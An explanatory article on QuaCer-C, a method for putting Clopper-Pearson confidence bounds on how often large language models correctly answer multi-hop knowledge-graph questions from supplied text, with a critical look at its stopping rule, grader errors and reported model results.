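# QuaCer-C, a statistical method for certifying how well language models answer questions from given text

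## What it means to certify a language model, and the statistics behind it

QuaCer-C is a method for putting statistical bounds on how often a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) correctly answers questions from passages in its prompt. The name stands for Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, three researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, released it in February 2024 and described it in detail in *Decoding Intelligence* (2024). After several revisions, the work appeared at the AISTATS conference in May 2026 under a new title, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*.

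QuaCer-C produces two numbers, say 0.46 and 0.58, and a confidence level, usually 95%. The numbers are lower and upper bounds on the model's probability of correctly answering a question drawn at random from a large, precisely described collection. This result is called a certificate, a term from the older field of neural-network verification, where it meant a much stronger guarantee.

### Proofs about every input

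A verifier in the older sense proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in some region. Write the network as a function $f$, the region as $\mathcal{X}$ and the desired property as $\psi$. The verifier has to establish

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \ \psi(f(x)).$$

Researchers have mostly studied local robustness. For example, given an image that a classifier correctly labels as a 7, they prove that the label stays the same as long as each pixel changes by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$. Ordinary testing can't prove this, because each test checks only one of the infinitely many possible altered images.

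The dominant technique is bound propagation. The verifier takes a whole range of inputs and computes, at each layer of the network, an interval that must contain each neuron's value. If the lowest possible score for "7" at the last layer exceeds the highest possible score for every other digit, the verifier has proved that the network classifies every input in the range as a 7.

But the intervals come out too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4. But $y_1 + y_2$ equals $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. The interval is twice as wide as it should be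 because the arithmetic treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as unrelated.

The wide interval is still correct, so a verifier that uses it will never report a false property as true. But it will return "unknown" more often, and the excess width compounds with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with plain intervals in parts of some small digit classifiers, the bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and up to about 790 in a six-layer one.

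Tighter methods keep each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the original input, so the $x_2$ terms in the example cancel. Exact methods split the region into smaller and smaller pieces until they can decide each one. The problem is NP-complete even for networks of ReLU neurons (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero), so the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

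Language models are transformers. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented what they describe as the first verifier for this architecture. The hard part was self-attention, which combines information from different positions in a text. It multiplies uncertain quantities together, and its output at each position depends on the input at all the others. They worked with classifiers that label a sentence as positive or negative. They let the numerical vectors that represent some of the words vary within a small ball, and computed how large the ball could be while still proving that the label stays the same.

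Three years later, the networks were still small. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) reports on attention networks that read handwritten digits and a transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) addresses the same problem, again for one given input and one given $\varepsilon$.

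### Why this does not reach large language models

The most obvious obstacle is size. A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), puts the practical limit of such verifiers at roughly ten million parameters, beyond which they either run out of time or produce bounds too loose to use. Phi-3 3B, one of the smaller models that Chaudhary and colleagues examined, has about three hundred times that number. Memory is also a limit. In one test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a network with a single very wide hidden layer, whose weights fill about 4 gigabytes, needed nearly 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor.

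Bound propagation also needs the model's weights, which the companies behind models such as GPT-4o and Gemini do not release. Outsiders can only send prompts and read the answers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, with only this access, a proof about every prompt requires, in the worst case, as many queries as there are prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of twenty tokens.

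More computing power and open weights might in principle remove both of these obstacles, but not the third, which is that the property is usually false. Chaudhary and colleagues note that a prompt tuned with some care can make a language model fail. A single such prompt refutes the statement "this model answers every prompt in the set correctly". A perfect verifier would therefore return "no" for practically every model, whether it fails on one prompt in a million or on half of them.

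### Bounding a probability instead

QuaCer-C replaces the yes-or-no question with a quantity. Let $D$ be a probability distribution over prompts $x$, each with its correct answer $y$. The object of interest is

$$p = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\text{the model's response to } x \text{ gives the answer } y\right].$$

A few failing prompts lower $p$ slightly instead of deciding the result on their own. Anyone can estimate $p$ by drawing prompts and grading the replies, so the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs and works on closed models and models of any size.

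A bound on $p$ does not guarantee a correct answer to any individual prompt, and it does not apply to prompts from outside $D$. If a hospital asks different questions from those in $D$, the certificate gives it no guarantee about the model's answers. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how $D$ is built, and a precise description of $D$ (a specification) is half of the method.

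Writing such a description requires many questions with known answers, which Chaudhary and colleagues get from knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a set of entities, called nodes, connected by labelled arrows that represent relations. The first one they used, Wikidata5m, has about five million nodes, each corresponding to a Wikipedia page and accompanied by that page's opening summary.

The running example starts at Chandler Bing, a character in the television series *Friends*. An arrow labeled "actor" leads from Chandler Bing to Matthew Perry, and another labeled "birth date" leads from Matthew Perry to 19 August 1969. This path gives the question "What is the birth date of the actor of Chandler Bing?" It is called a multi-hop question because answering it takes two or more steps along the graph. A path through $l$ nodes makes a question of $l-1$ steps, in which the model receives the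 names of the first node and all the relations and has to identify the last node. The prompt also contains text about the entities on the path, so the model can look up each step. Only the final answer is scored, so a model that correctly guesses 19 August 1969 scores the same as one that found Matthew Perry first.

Most entities and relations have more than one name, or alias. For example, a question may say "birth date" where the supporting text says "date of birth". Chaudhary and colleagues also draw these aliases at random, which makes the possible prompts more varied and far more numerous. They estimated an average of $3 \times 10^{15}$ distinct questions for each of the fifty neighbourhoods of Wikidata5m in their experiments, so asking every question about one neighbourhood would take close to 100,000 years at a thousand questions a second.

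### The Clopper-Pearson interval

So one samples. Draw $n$ prompts independently from $D$, put each to the model, and count the correct answers. If the true probability is $p$, the count $K$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr_p(K=k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The fraction $k/n$ is the obvious estimate of $p$, but it doesn't show how far off it might be. QuaCer-C adds an interval that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which excludes every value of $p$ under which the observed count would be too surprising.

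Suppose the model got $k$ answers right. If $p$ were very small, $k$ or more successes would hardly ever occur. Now raise $p$ until the chance of $k$ or more successes climbs to $\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate one is willing to accept (0.05 for 95% confidence). That value is the lower endpoint $p_L$. The upper endpoint $p_U$ comes from the opposite direction, by lowering $p$ from 1 until the chance of $k$ or fewer successes reaches $\alpha/2$. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write the two conditions as

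$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

Solving these sums directly is awkward, but there is a shortcut. Scatter $n$ random numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and count how many fall below $p$. That count has exactly the binomial distribution above. At least $k$ of the numbers fall below $p$ precisely when the $k$-th smallest does, and the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers follows a standard curve, the Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$. The first sum is therefore the probability that a Beta variable lies below $p_L$, and a similar argument with the $(k+1)$-th smallest number handles the second. With $B(q;a,b)$ for the point below which a Beta$(a,b)$ variable falls with probability $q$,

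$$p_L = B\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\right), \qquad p_U = B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\right).$$

Any statistics package can compute these quickly. The formulas don't cover the two extreme cases, so by convention $p_L=0$ when every answer is wrong and $p_U=1$ when every answer is right.

The interval is guaranteed to contain the true $p$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The lower endpoint exceeds $p$ only when the observed count is so high that the probability of a count at least that high, given $p$, is below $\alpha/2$. The total probability of all such counts is also below $\alpha/2$. The same argument applies to the upper endpoint, so the interval misses $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds for every $n$ and every $p$, without requiring a large sample or a normal approximation.

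The April 2025 version uses $n = 250$ prompts per certificate. If the model answers 130 of them correctly, the estimate is 0.52, and the 95% confidence interval runs from the 2.5% point of Beta(130, 121) to the 97.5% point of Beta(131, 120), about 0.46 to 0.58. Halving the width takes four times as many prompts, so 520 correct out of 1,000 gives an interval of about 0.49 to 0.55. The number of possible prompts in $D$ does not enter the formula, so 250 draws give the same precision whether $D$ contains $10^{6}$ prompts or $10^{15}$.

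Now suppose that the model gets all 250 right. The first condition shrinks to $p_L^{250} = 0.025$, so

$$p_L = 0.025^{1/250} \approx 0.985.$$

A model that fails on one prompt in seventy would still get a perfect score in about one in forty such tests, so a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of almost 1.5%. That may be good enough for a reading test, but, as Nazeri and colleagues stress, it is a weak result if the failures in question are rare and serious.

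### What the guarantee rests on

The derivation used the binomial formula, and that formula holds only under certain conditions.

The draws must be independent and come from one distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues ensure this for the prompts by writing $D$ as a small random program and running it afresh for each prompt. Prompts can be similar, as questions about the same few entities will be, and still be independent, because independence depends only on how they are drawn. The model must also stay the same throughout the test. If a company updates a hosted model halfway through, the 250 answers come from two different models, and the interval doesn't describe either of them.

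The number $n$ must be fixed in advance. If a tester checks the interval after every ten prompts and stops as soon as the lower bound exceeds some target, the 95% confidence level no longer applies, because each check is another chance for the bound to exceed the target by luck.

The grader must also be right, because the interval bounds the probability that the grader marks an answer as correct. In the April 2025 version, the model chooses from numbered options, and a pattern-matching rule marks an answer as correct if it contains the words "correct answer:" followed by the right number. The rule allows stray spaces and brackets, but an answer that names the right option in other words is marked wrong. Grading errors don't shrink as $n$ grows. If a grader wrongly fails one answer in ten, the estimate drops by ten points, more than the margin of about six points on either side of the estimate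 in the 130-out-of-250 case.

Chaudhary and colleagues checked the formula by simulation. They took ten evenly spaced values of the true probability between 0 and 1, generated 1,000 Clopper-Pearson intervals for each, and counted how many contained the true value. The share was "almost always more than 95%". By the argument above, the long-run share should never fall below 95%, but with only 1,000 intervals the measured share varies by about 0.7 percentage points, so occasional dips are expected. The share usually exceeds 95% because counts are whole numbers, so the tail probabilities can rarely equal 2.5% exactly, and the interval is wider than it would otherwise need to be. The simulation is a sound check of the formula and the code, but it can't test the conditions above, because its draws are independent and its grading is perfect by construction.

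### What "95%" refers to

The 95% in a 95% certificate describes how reliably the procedure produces intervals that contain the true $p$, not how often the model is right. The model in the first worked case is right about half the time, and it still has a 95% certificate. If many testers each drew their own 250 prompts and computed their own interval, at least 95% of those intervals would, in the long run, contain $p$. Any particular interval either contains $p$ or doesn't, and nobody can tell which from the interval alone.

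The chance that at least one certificate is wrong grows with the number of certificates. Someone who computes fifty at 95% confidence, one for each of fifty distributions, should be prepared for two or three to have bounds that don't contain the true value. Each certificate is still valid, but the 95% confidence applies to each one separately, not to the claim that all fifty hold at once. If the errors are independent, the guaranteed chance that all fifty hold is only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%.

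## The first version, February 2024

Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) introduced QuaCer-C in a short paper, *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, presented at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. By April 2025 they had heavily revised the paper and retitled it *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*. The 2024 procedure had the same basic design as the later ones, but it graded answers differently and used a different rule for when to stop asking questions.

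### Cleaning the graph

Chaudhary and colleagues first removed parts of Wikidata5m because a question with two right answers is hard to grade. They deleted relations that make questions ambiguous, such as "instance of", "subclass of" and "part of", and every relation that can lead from one entity to several others. For example, "parent of" can lead to several children, so a longer question that passes through it could continue in several ways. As a result, the certificates don't cover questions with several correct answers.

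They then discarded any arrow from entity A to entity B unless A's text mentioned B or B's text mentioned A. This makes it likely, but doesn't guarantee, that the prompt contains the information needed to answer. A text can mention Matthew Perry without saying that he played Chandler Bing, so a model may fail such a question without having misread the text.

### From a pivot node to a prompt

Each specification has a pivot node, the entity where all its questions begin. To make one prompt, the program draws a path length between 1 and 5. It then runs a depth-first search from the pivot, following arrows and backing up only at dead ends, until it has a path of that length.

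Drawing the path length first gives each length about a fifth of the prompts. There are usually many more long paths than short ones, so drawing evenly from all paths would produce mostly long questions.

The search also makes some paths more likely than others, which can affect the model's probability of success. Suppose it picks at random among the available arrows at each step, and a pivot has two neighbours, one with a single onward arrow and one with nine. Of the ten two-step paths, the search takes the one through the first neighbour half the time and each of the others one time in eighteen. A model that fails only on the path through the first neighbour has a 0.5 probability of success under this distribution, but 0.9 if all ten paths are equally likely.

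The program writes the question by working backwards from the end of the path. For the path from Chandler Bing to Matthew Perry to 19 August 1969, it writes "What is", then "the birth date of", then "the actor of", and finally the name of the pivot, Chandler Bing. It picks a random alias for each relation and for the pivot.

The program adds a distractor (text about a related entity that doesn't lead to the answer) to the texts of the entities on the path. It also adds a sentence linking the pivot to the alias in the question with the words "is also known as". It adds no such sentence for relations, so the model has to recognise that "birth date" and "date of birth" mean the same thing.

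### Grading and stopping

The model answers in its own words. A program first searches the reply for any of the correct entity's aliases and marks the answer correct if it finds one. Otherwise, a second language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, uses the question, the correct answer and the reply to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. Chaudhary and colleagues set this second model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero to make its grading consistent.

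They illustrate the need for this second stage with a reply of "Urinary Bladder" where the correct answer is "Bladder". It's an odd example, because a search for "Bladder" would already match this reply. The second stage matters more for replies that share no wording with any listed alias.

The program computes the Clopper-Pearson interval as the verdicts come in, and stops when the interval is narrower than 0.1 or after 500 prompts. In practice, it never needs all 500. The interval is widest when a model gets half the answers right, and even then it drops below 0.1 after about 400 prompts. At 90% correct, about 160 are enough.

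### Results

Chaudhary and colleagues certified five open models on fifty specifications at 95% confidence. They tested the 7B and 13B versions (7 and 13 billion parameters) of Meta's Llama-2 and of Vicuna, a Llama model further trained on chatbot conversations, as well as Mistral AI's Mistral 7B.

| Model | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.55 | 0.65 |
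| Vicuna 7B | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The models answered only a little over half of the questions correctly, even though the prompts included the relevant texts. Chaudhary and colleagues also changed the aliases in the prompts and estimated the models' robustness to this at about 60%. Using another name for the same thing often changed the answer. The certificates already account for this weakness, because every prompt uses random aliases.

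Chaudhary and colleagues concluded that comprehension improves with the number of parameters and that Mistral does worse than the other models. The table alone isn't enough to confirm or reject either conclusion. The intervals for the two Llama-2 models share the range from 0.55 to 0.60, the intervals for the two Vicuna models overlap just as much, and Mistral's interval overlaps with all four. But overlap doesn't show that two models are equally good, so the claims need a closer test. The calculations from here on are not from the paper, but apply standard formulas to its published figures.

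An interval 0.10 wide corresponds to a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.025. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.035, so a gap of 0.05 between two models on a single specification is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be luck.

Averaging over fifty specifications reduces the standard error to $0.025/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.0035$ for one model and 0.005 for the difference between two. In both families, the gap between the 7B and 13B models is 0.05, ten times the standard error of the difference. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so the results support the claim about size for these fifty specifications, though they cover only two pairs of models.

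The claim about Mistral is weaker. Mistral trails Llama-2 7B by 0.03, which is well beyond sampling error, but it trails Vicuna 7B by only 0.01. Since the bounds have two decimals, the real gap between Mistral's average and Vicuna's could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.02.

None of this shows that the same ranking would hold for other pivot nodes. That depends on how much the gap between two models varies from one pivot to the next, which an average does not measure.

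### One average and fifty certificates

The two figures for Llama-2 7B are the mean of fifty lower bounds and the mean of fifty upper bounds, so together they are not a certificate. The 95% confidence level applies to each of the fifty original intervals, not to the interval between the two means.

The range from 0.50 to 0.60 is much wider than necessary for estimating the model's average accuracy on the fifty specifications. With a standard error of 0.0035, a 95% interval for that average would extend only about 0.007 on either side of 0.55. The range is also nearly useless for judging accuracy on any single specification, because a model that scores 0.55 on all fifty has the same average as one that scores 0.30 on half of them and 0.80 on the rest. Someone who cares about questions on one entity needs that entity's own certificate.

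Some of the individual certificates are probably wrong. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of wrong certificates is up to $50 \times 0.05 = 2.5$ per model, or 12.5 across all 250, whether or not the errors are independent.

A tester who wants 95% confidence that all fifty certificates hold can divide the permitted error among them, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each certificate then gets an error rate of $0.05/50 = 0.001$, and the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.05. The lower error rate makes each interval about 1.7 times as wide, because the interval extends about 3.29 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. An interval 0.10 wide becomes 0.17 wide. Getting back to 0.10 would take about 2.8 times as many prompts, or roughly 1,100 per specification, which is more than twice the cap of 500.

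### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

The Clopper-Pearson guarantee assumes a fixed number of prompts, but in the 2024 version that number depends on the answers. In *Exact Group Sequential Methods for Estimating a Binomial Proportion*, Chen and Chen (2013) criticise an earlier statistician for the same step, calling it a "fundamental flaw" to assume that a fixed-sample interval keeps its confidence level when sampling stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

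For example, suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.89 and the program checks the interval's width after every prompt. If the first 36 answers are all correct, the interval runs from about 0.90 to 1, so the program stops with a certificate that misses the true value. The probability of this is $0.89^{36}$, or about 1.5%. If the number of prompts were fixed at 36 in advance, this would be the only way for the lower bound to end up too high. But under the stopping rule, it can also happen after one early mistake. If the model makes no more mistakes up to the 54th prompt, the program stops there, again with a lower bound of about 0.90. The same can happen a little later after two early mistakes. Together, the three cases have a probability of about 3%, already more than the 2.5% that the interval is supposed to allow on that side.

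That is still a small excess, and it should be smaller at the accuracies in the table. When 50% to 60% of the answers are correct, the interval's width barely depends on the exact number correct, so the program stops after about 390 to 405 prompts.

Published figures for another rule that stops at a target width also suggest a loss of around one percentage point of confidence. Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei (2017), in *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials*, list the adjustments that the statistician Frey recommends for that rule. For a margin of 0.05 on either side, the same as in QuaCer-C, Frey computes each interval as if the permitted error rate were 0.0433, to keep the real rate within 0.05. For a margin of 0.10, where samples are smaller, the figure is 0.0356. Frey's intervals use a normal approximation, so the numbers don't transfer exactly to QuaCer-C. Later versions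 of QuaCer-C avoid the problem by fixing the number of prompts in advance.

### A grader that makes mistakes

Errors in grading could matter more. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Mistral as a grader on 1,000 answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Half were correct answers, which another model, Gemini Pro, had reworded where it could. The other half were wrong options from the same questions. Mistral graded 85% of the answers correctly.

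*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such errors with two numbers, and its framework fits this case. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the grader accepts a correct answer, and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the expected share of accepted answers is

$$q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = (1-q_0) + (q_1+q_0-1)\,\theta.$$

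Grading errors multiply the true gap between two models by the factor in front of $\theta$. If the grader misjudged 15% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, the factor would be $0.85+0.85-1 = 0.7$. Two models with true accuracies of 0.50 and 0.60 would then score 0.50 and 0.57, a gap of 0.07 instead of 0.10. A tester who knew the error rates could correct the scores by reversing the formula, but that would also widen an interval of 0.10 to about 0.14.

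Alias matching reduces this effect. Most correct replies probably contain a listed name, so they pass without going to Mistral, which can't then wrongly reject them. In the best case, alias matching recognises every correct answer and the factor rises to 0.85. It can't go higher because wrong answers still go to Mistral, which would accept 15% of them.

Those wrongly accepted answers raise every score. In this best case, a model with a true accuracy of 0.47 would score 0.55, the midpoint of Llama-2 7B's interval. The interval starts at 0.50, so it would miss the true accuracy. The 15% is only an illustration, though, since a wrong date may be much easier to reject than a plausible wrong option from an exam.

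Alias matching can also accept wrong answers. The prompt contains text about the correct entity, so a model that copies out large parts of the prompt may name the right answer without choosing it. Wordy models would benefit most. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons can go wrong when a grader's error rates differ between models. If the share of wrong answers accepted were two percentage points higher for Vicuna 7B than for Mistral, that alone would produce a gap of about 0.01, as large as the one in the table.

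Mistral 7B was also both the grader and one of the models being tested. If it favoured its own phrasing, its true accuracy would be lower than its score suggests, and its last place would be more certain. If it graded its own answers more harshly, the ranking could be wrong. An accuracy figure from MMLU can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it doesn't compare how Mistral grades different models' answers.

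## Redesigned prompts and new results, October 2024 to May 2026

In October 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues redesigned the test. The model now picks from numbered options, a pattern-matching rule, rather than a second language model, grades its answers, and each certificate uses exactly 250 prompts. In April 2025 they renamed the method LLMCert-C, added medical questions and published new results for eight models. One certificate takes 10 to 20 minutes, so a set of fifty takes roughly 8 to 17 hours.

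### Wrong turns in the text

The February 2024 version deleted every relation that can lead from one entity to several others. The October version keeps these relations as long as the whole path leads to only one answer. Suppose a woman has two children, Ann and Ben, and the graph lists an employer only for Ann. "The employer of this woman's child" then has one answer, but a reader can still go wrong at the first step by following Ben.

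Ben is a distractor under the new formal definition. Let $N'$ be the set of entities on the path and $a$ the answer. An entity $\tilde v$ outside $N'$ is a distractor if the same relation leads from some $v$ in $N'$ to both $\tilde v$ and some $v'$ in $N'$, where $v' \neq a$. The condition $v' \neq a$ excludes a second employer of Ann, because that employer would also be a correct answer.

A one-step question has no distractors because its only step leads to the answer. The program chooses path lengths of two to five entities with equal probability, so about a quarter of the Wikidata5m prompts contain one-step questions. In the Distractor setting, the program can only shuffle these prompts' supporting text.

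Chaudhary and colleagues stop at five entities because longer chains lose their meaning. Their example goes from Paul Sophus Epstein through his place of death, its administrative unit, the country and a popular artist to that artist's genre. Even with this limit, each specification has from about $10^{12}$ to about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ possible questions (about $3 \times 10^{15}$ on average), without counting the different answer lists that can accompany each question.

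The answer list always contains the right answer. In the Distractor setting, the program adds distractors next, then other entities from the path, then entities related to them. The Vanilla setting leaves out the distractors.

### Nine clinical patterns

The medical questions come from PrimeKG, a knowledge graph for precision medicine. Many clinical questions combine several conditions, which a single path can't express. The April 2025 version therefore generalizes paths to directed acyclic subgraphs, in which arrows may branch and merge but never form a loop.

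A Wikidata5m specification fixes the starting entity and varies the relations, while a PrimeKG specification fixes the relations and varies the entities. A PrimeKG certificate therefore covers a type of question. Chaudhary and colleagues wrote nine PrimeKG specifications by hand, modelled on common patterns of clinical reasoning.

One pattern gives the question "Which drug treats disease B but is contraindicated for disease A?", where "contraindicated" means that patients with disease A should not take the drug. The pattern has three nodes, a drug and two diseases, with one arrow for each relation. The program finds the trios in PrimeKG that match this pattern, draws one at random, picks one of five to seven wordings, and fills in the names.

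Suppose high blood pressure is drawn as disease B, asthma as disease A and propranolol as the drug. Propranolol lowers blood pressure but can narrow the airways, so it meets both requirements. The prompt contains text about all three, followed by the answer options.

The obvious mistake would be to choose a drug that treats high blood pressure but is safe for people with asthma, but the formal definition of a distractor seems to exclude such a drug. It rules out any entity that has the same relation to the entity just before the answer as the answer does, on the grounds that it would also be correct. That reasoning holds on a path, but here two relations meet at the answer, and a drug can satisfy one without the other. If the program follows the definition literally, the PrimeKG distractors are easier to reject than they could be.

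### The April 2025 results

The table gives the lower and upper bounds for the uncompressed models, averaged over fifty specifications for Wikidata5m and nine for PrimeKG. The baseline is each model's accuracy on a fixed set of fifty questions per specification, with one name for each entity and relation and no added noise.

| Model | Wikidata5m Vanilla | Wikidata5m Distractor | Wikidata5m baseline | PrimeKG Vanilla | PrimeKG Distractor | PrimeKG baseline |
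|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.87 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.88 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.72–0.83 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.81 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.99 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.54–0.66 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.63 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 0.50–0.63 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.61 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.97 |
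| Phi-3 3B | 0.50–0.61 | 0.32–0.45 | 0.58 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.43–0.55 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.51 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.48 |

Newer models have superseded all eight, so these figures don't show what current models can do. They are still useful for checking the conclusions that Chaudhary and colleagues drew from them. The calculations below use the midpoint of each interval as the model's approximate accuracy.

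#### Distractors

Chaudhary and colleagues report that the upper bounds in the Distractor setting are consistently below the lower bounds in the Vanilla setting. They tested thirteen configurations, including a compressed form of each of the five open models. On Wikidata5m, the claim holds for eleven configurations and fails for both forms of Llama-3.2 1B. On PrimeKG, it clearly holds for only four. Four others, including Gemini-1.5-Pro, have overlapping intervals, and in the remaining five the two bounds are equal to two decimal places.

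Distractors still lowered the average of every configuration. On Wikidata5m, Llama-3.2 1B fell from about 0.36 to 0.28, a drop of more than ten standard errors when averaged over fifty specifications, so the distractor effect is real even where the intervals overlap. The effect is also large for most models on Wikidata5m. Gemini-1.5-Flash, for example, lost 28 percentage points.

The cause of the drop is less clear, because the Distractor setting shuffles the text, adds a passage about a distractor and puts distractors among the answer options, all at once. A model might have answered correctly with the extra passage if the answer options had stayed the same.

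#### Static benchmarks

According to Chaudhary and colleagues, the baseline scores "approach or surpass" the average upper bounds, which suggests that ordinary benchmarks inflate performance. However, 25 of the 26 baseline scores fall between the Vanilla bounds or equal one of them. The exception is the compressed Llama-3.2 3B on PrimeKG, which scored 0.84 against an upper bound of 0.83.

On Wikidata5m, all thirteen baseline scores are above the middle of the Vanilla interval, by about three points on average. The baseline uses fixed names while the certificates use random aliases, so the baseline could just be an easier test.

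The baseline scores are far above the Distractor bounds, but the baseline questions contain no distractors, so a fixed set of questions with distractors might have shown the same drop. The same applies to another of the paper's examples, in which Phi-3 14B beats Llama-3.2 11B on the PrimeKG baseline but Llama has the higher Distractor bounds. The baseline gap is only one point on 450 questions, which could easily be luck, and the two tests measure different things. The advantage of the certificates here comes more from the choice of prompts than from the statistics.

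#### Size and compression

Within the Llama family, larger models did better in every setting. On Wikidata5m, the Vanilla midpoint rose from about 0.36 for the 1B model to 0.49 for 3B and 0.57 for 11B. The pattern was weaker for the Phi-3 models. The 14B model scored about 0.05 higher than the 3B model in the Vanilla setting, but the two were practically equal with distractors on Wikidata5m. Phi-3 3B nearly matched Llama-3.2 11B on Wikidata5m, though it has about a third of the parameters.

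The three closed models, GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, did best overall, but their developers haven't published their sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that special training could explain their lead.

They also claim a formal ranking of models, in which one model beats another if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. In their example, Gemini-1.5-Pro beats Llama-3.2 11B "for all settings". The published figures support this on Wikidata5m. On PrimeKG, Gemini's lower bounds of 0.97 and 0.92 equal Llama's upper bounds, so the figures don't establish the ranking by that rule. The abstract of the AISTATS paper, which the conference selected as a spotlight, again claims the first formal performance hierarchies among these models but gives no figures.

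Four-bit compression stores each of a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but loses precision. On Wikidata5m in the Vanilla setting, the Phi-3 models lost about 1.5 points and the Llama models lost between 3 and 5.5. The largest losses were on PrimeKG, where Llama-3.2 1B lost more than ten points in both settings.

Chaudhary and colleagues say this contradicts earlier work suggesting that 4-bit models can keep their knowledge and reasoning ability. The contradiction is slight for Phi-3. The compressed Phi-3 3B did three points better than the original on PrimeKG with distractors, but this may be chance, since there were only nine specifications.

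### How a change in the prompt changed the results

The April 2025 table looks very different from the October 2024 results. Gemini-1.5-Flash appears in both, on the same graph and under the same two headings:

| Gemini-1.5-Flash on Wikidata5m | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.46–0.58 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Distractor | 0.42–0.55 | 0.43–0.56 |

The Vanilla result rose by about 25 points, while the Distractor result barely changed. A better model or a more lenient grader would probably have raised both, so the cause is likely specific to the Vanilla prompts.

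In the April 2025 appendix, the Vanilla context leaves out sentences about competing relations, which the supposedly clean prompts of October 2024 could still contain. In the example of the woman with two children, this would remove the sentence that names Ben as her child. The model then reads about only one child and can't follow the wrong one.

This also explains why the two versions reached different conclusions about noise. In October, Chaudhary and colleagues found only small differences between the settings, and suggested that the long, unstructured texts were already hard without distractors. In April, they reported that distractors exposed a serious weakness. For Gemini-1.5-Flash, the drop caused by distractors had grown from about 4 points to 28, almost entirely because the prompts without them had become easier.

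Both sets of bounds are valid, but they describe different distributions of prompts. A certificate holds only for its exact specification, including the sentences that the program leaves out. The label "Gemini-1.5-Flash on Wikidata5m, Vanilla" is not precise enough to determine which bounds apply. The lower figures are probably more relevant to how the model handles ordinary documents, since those do mention people's other children.

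The appendix to the April version mixes the two designs. Its additional experiments start from the October figures, so they show how the older prompts behaved:

- Gemini-1.5-Flash had the same average bounds, 0.46 to 0.58, whether the prompt contained two, three, four or five worked examples.
- Distractors near the end of the path were no harder than distractors near the start or spread evenly. Chaudhary and colleagues had expected those near the answer to be harder, and the main experiments on Wikidata5m favour them for that reason.
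- For GPT-4o, distractors did the most damage on two-step questions, and the difference between settings shrank as questions got longer.

In another experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues prompted Phi-3 3B to work step by step by naming the starting entity, following one relation at a time, and checking that the result was among the options. The model's Vanilla bounds rose by 0.11, from 0.34–0.46 to 0.45–0.57. Its replies were also five to eight times as long, and they give this as their reason for not using the technique more widely.

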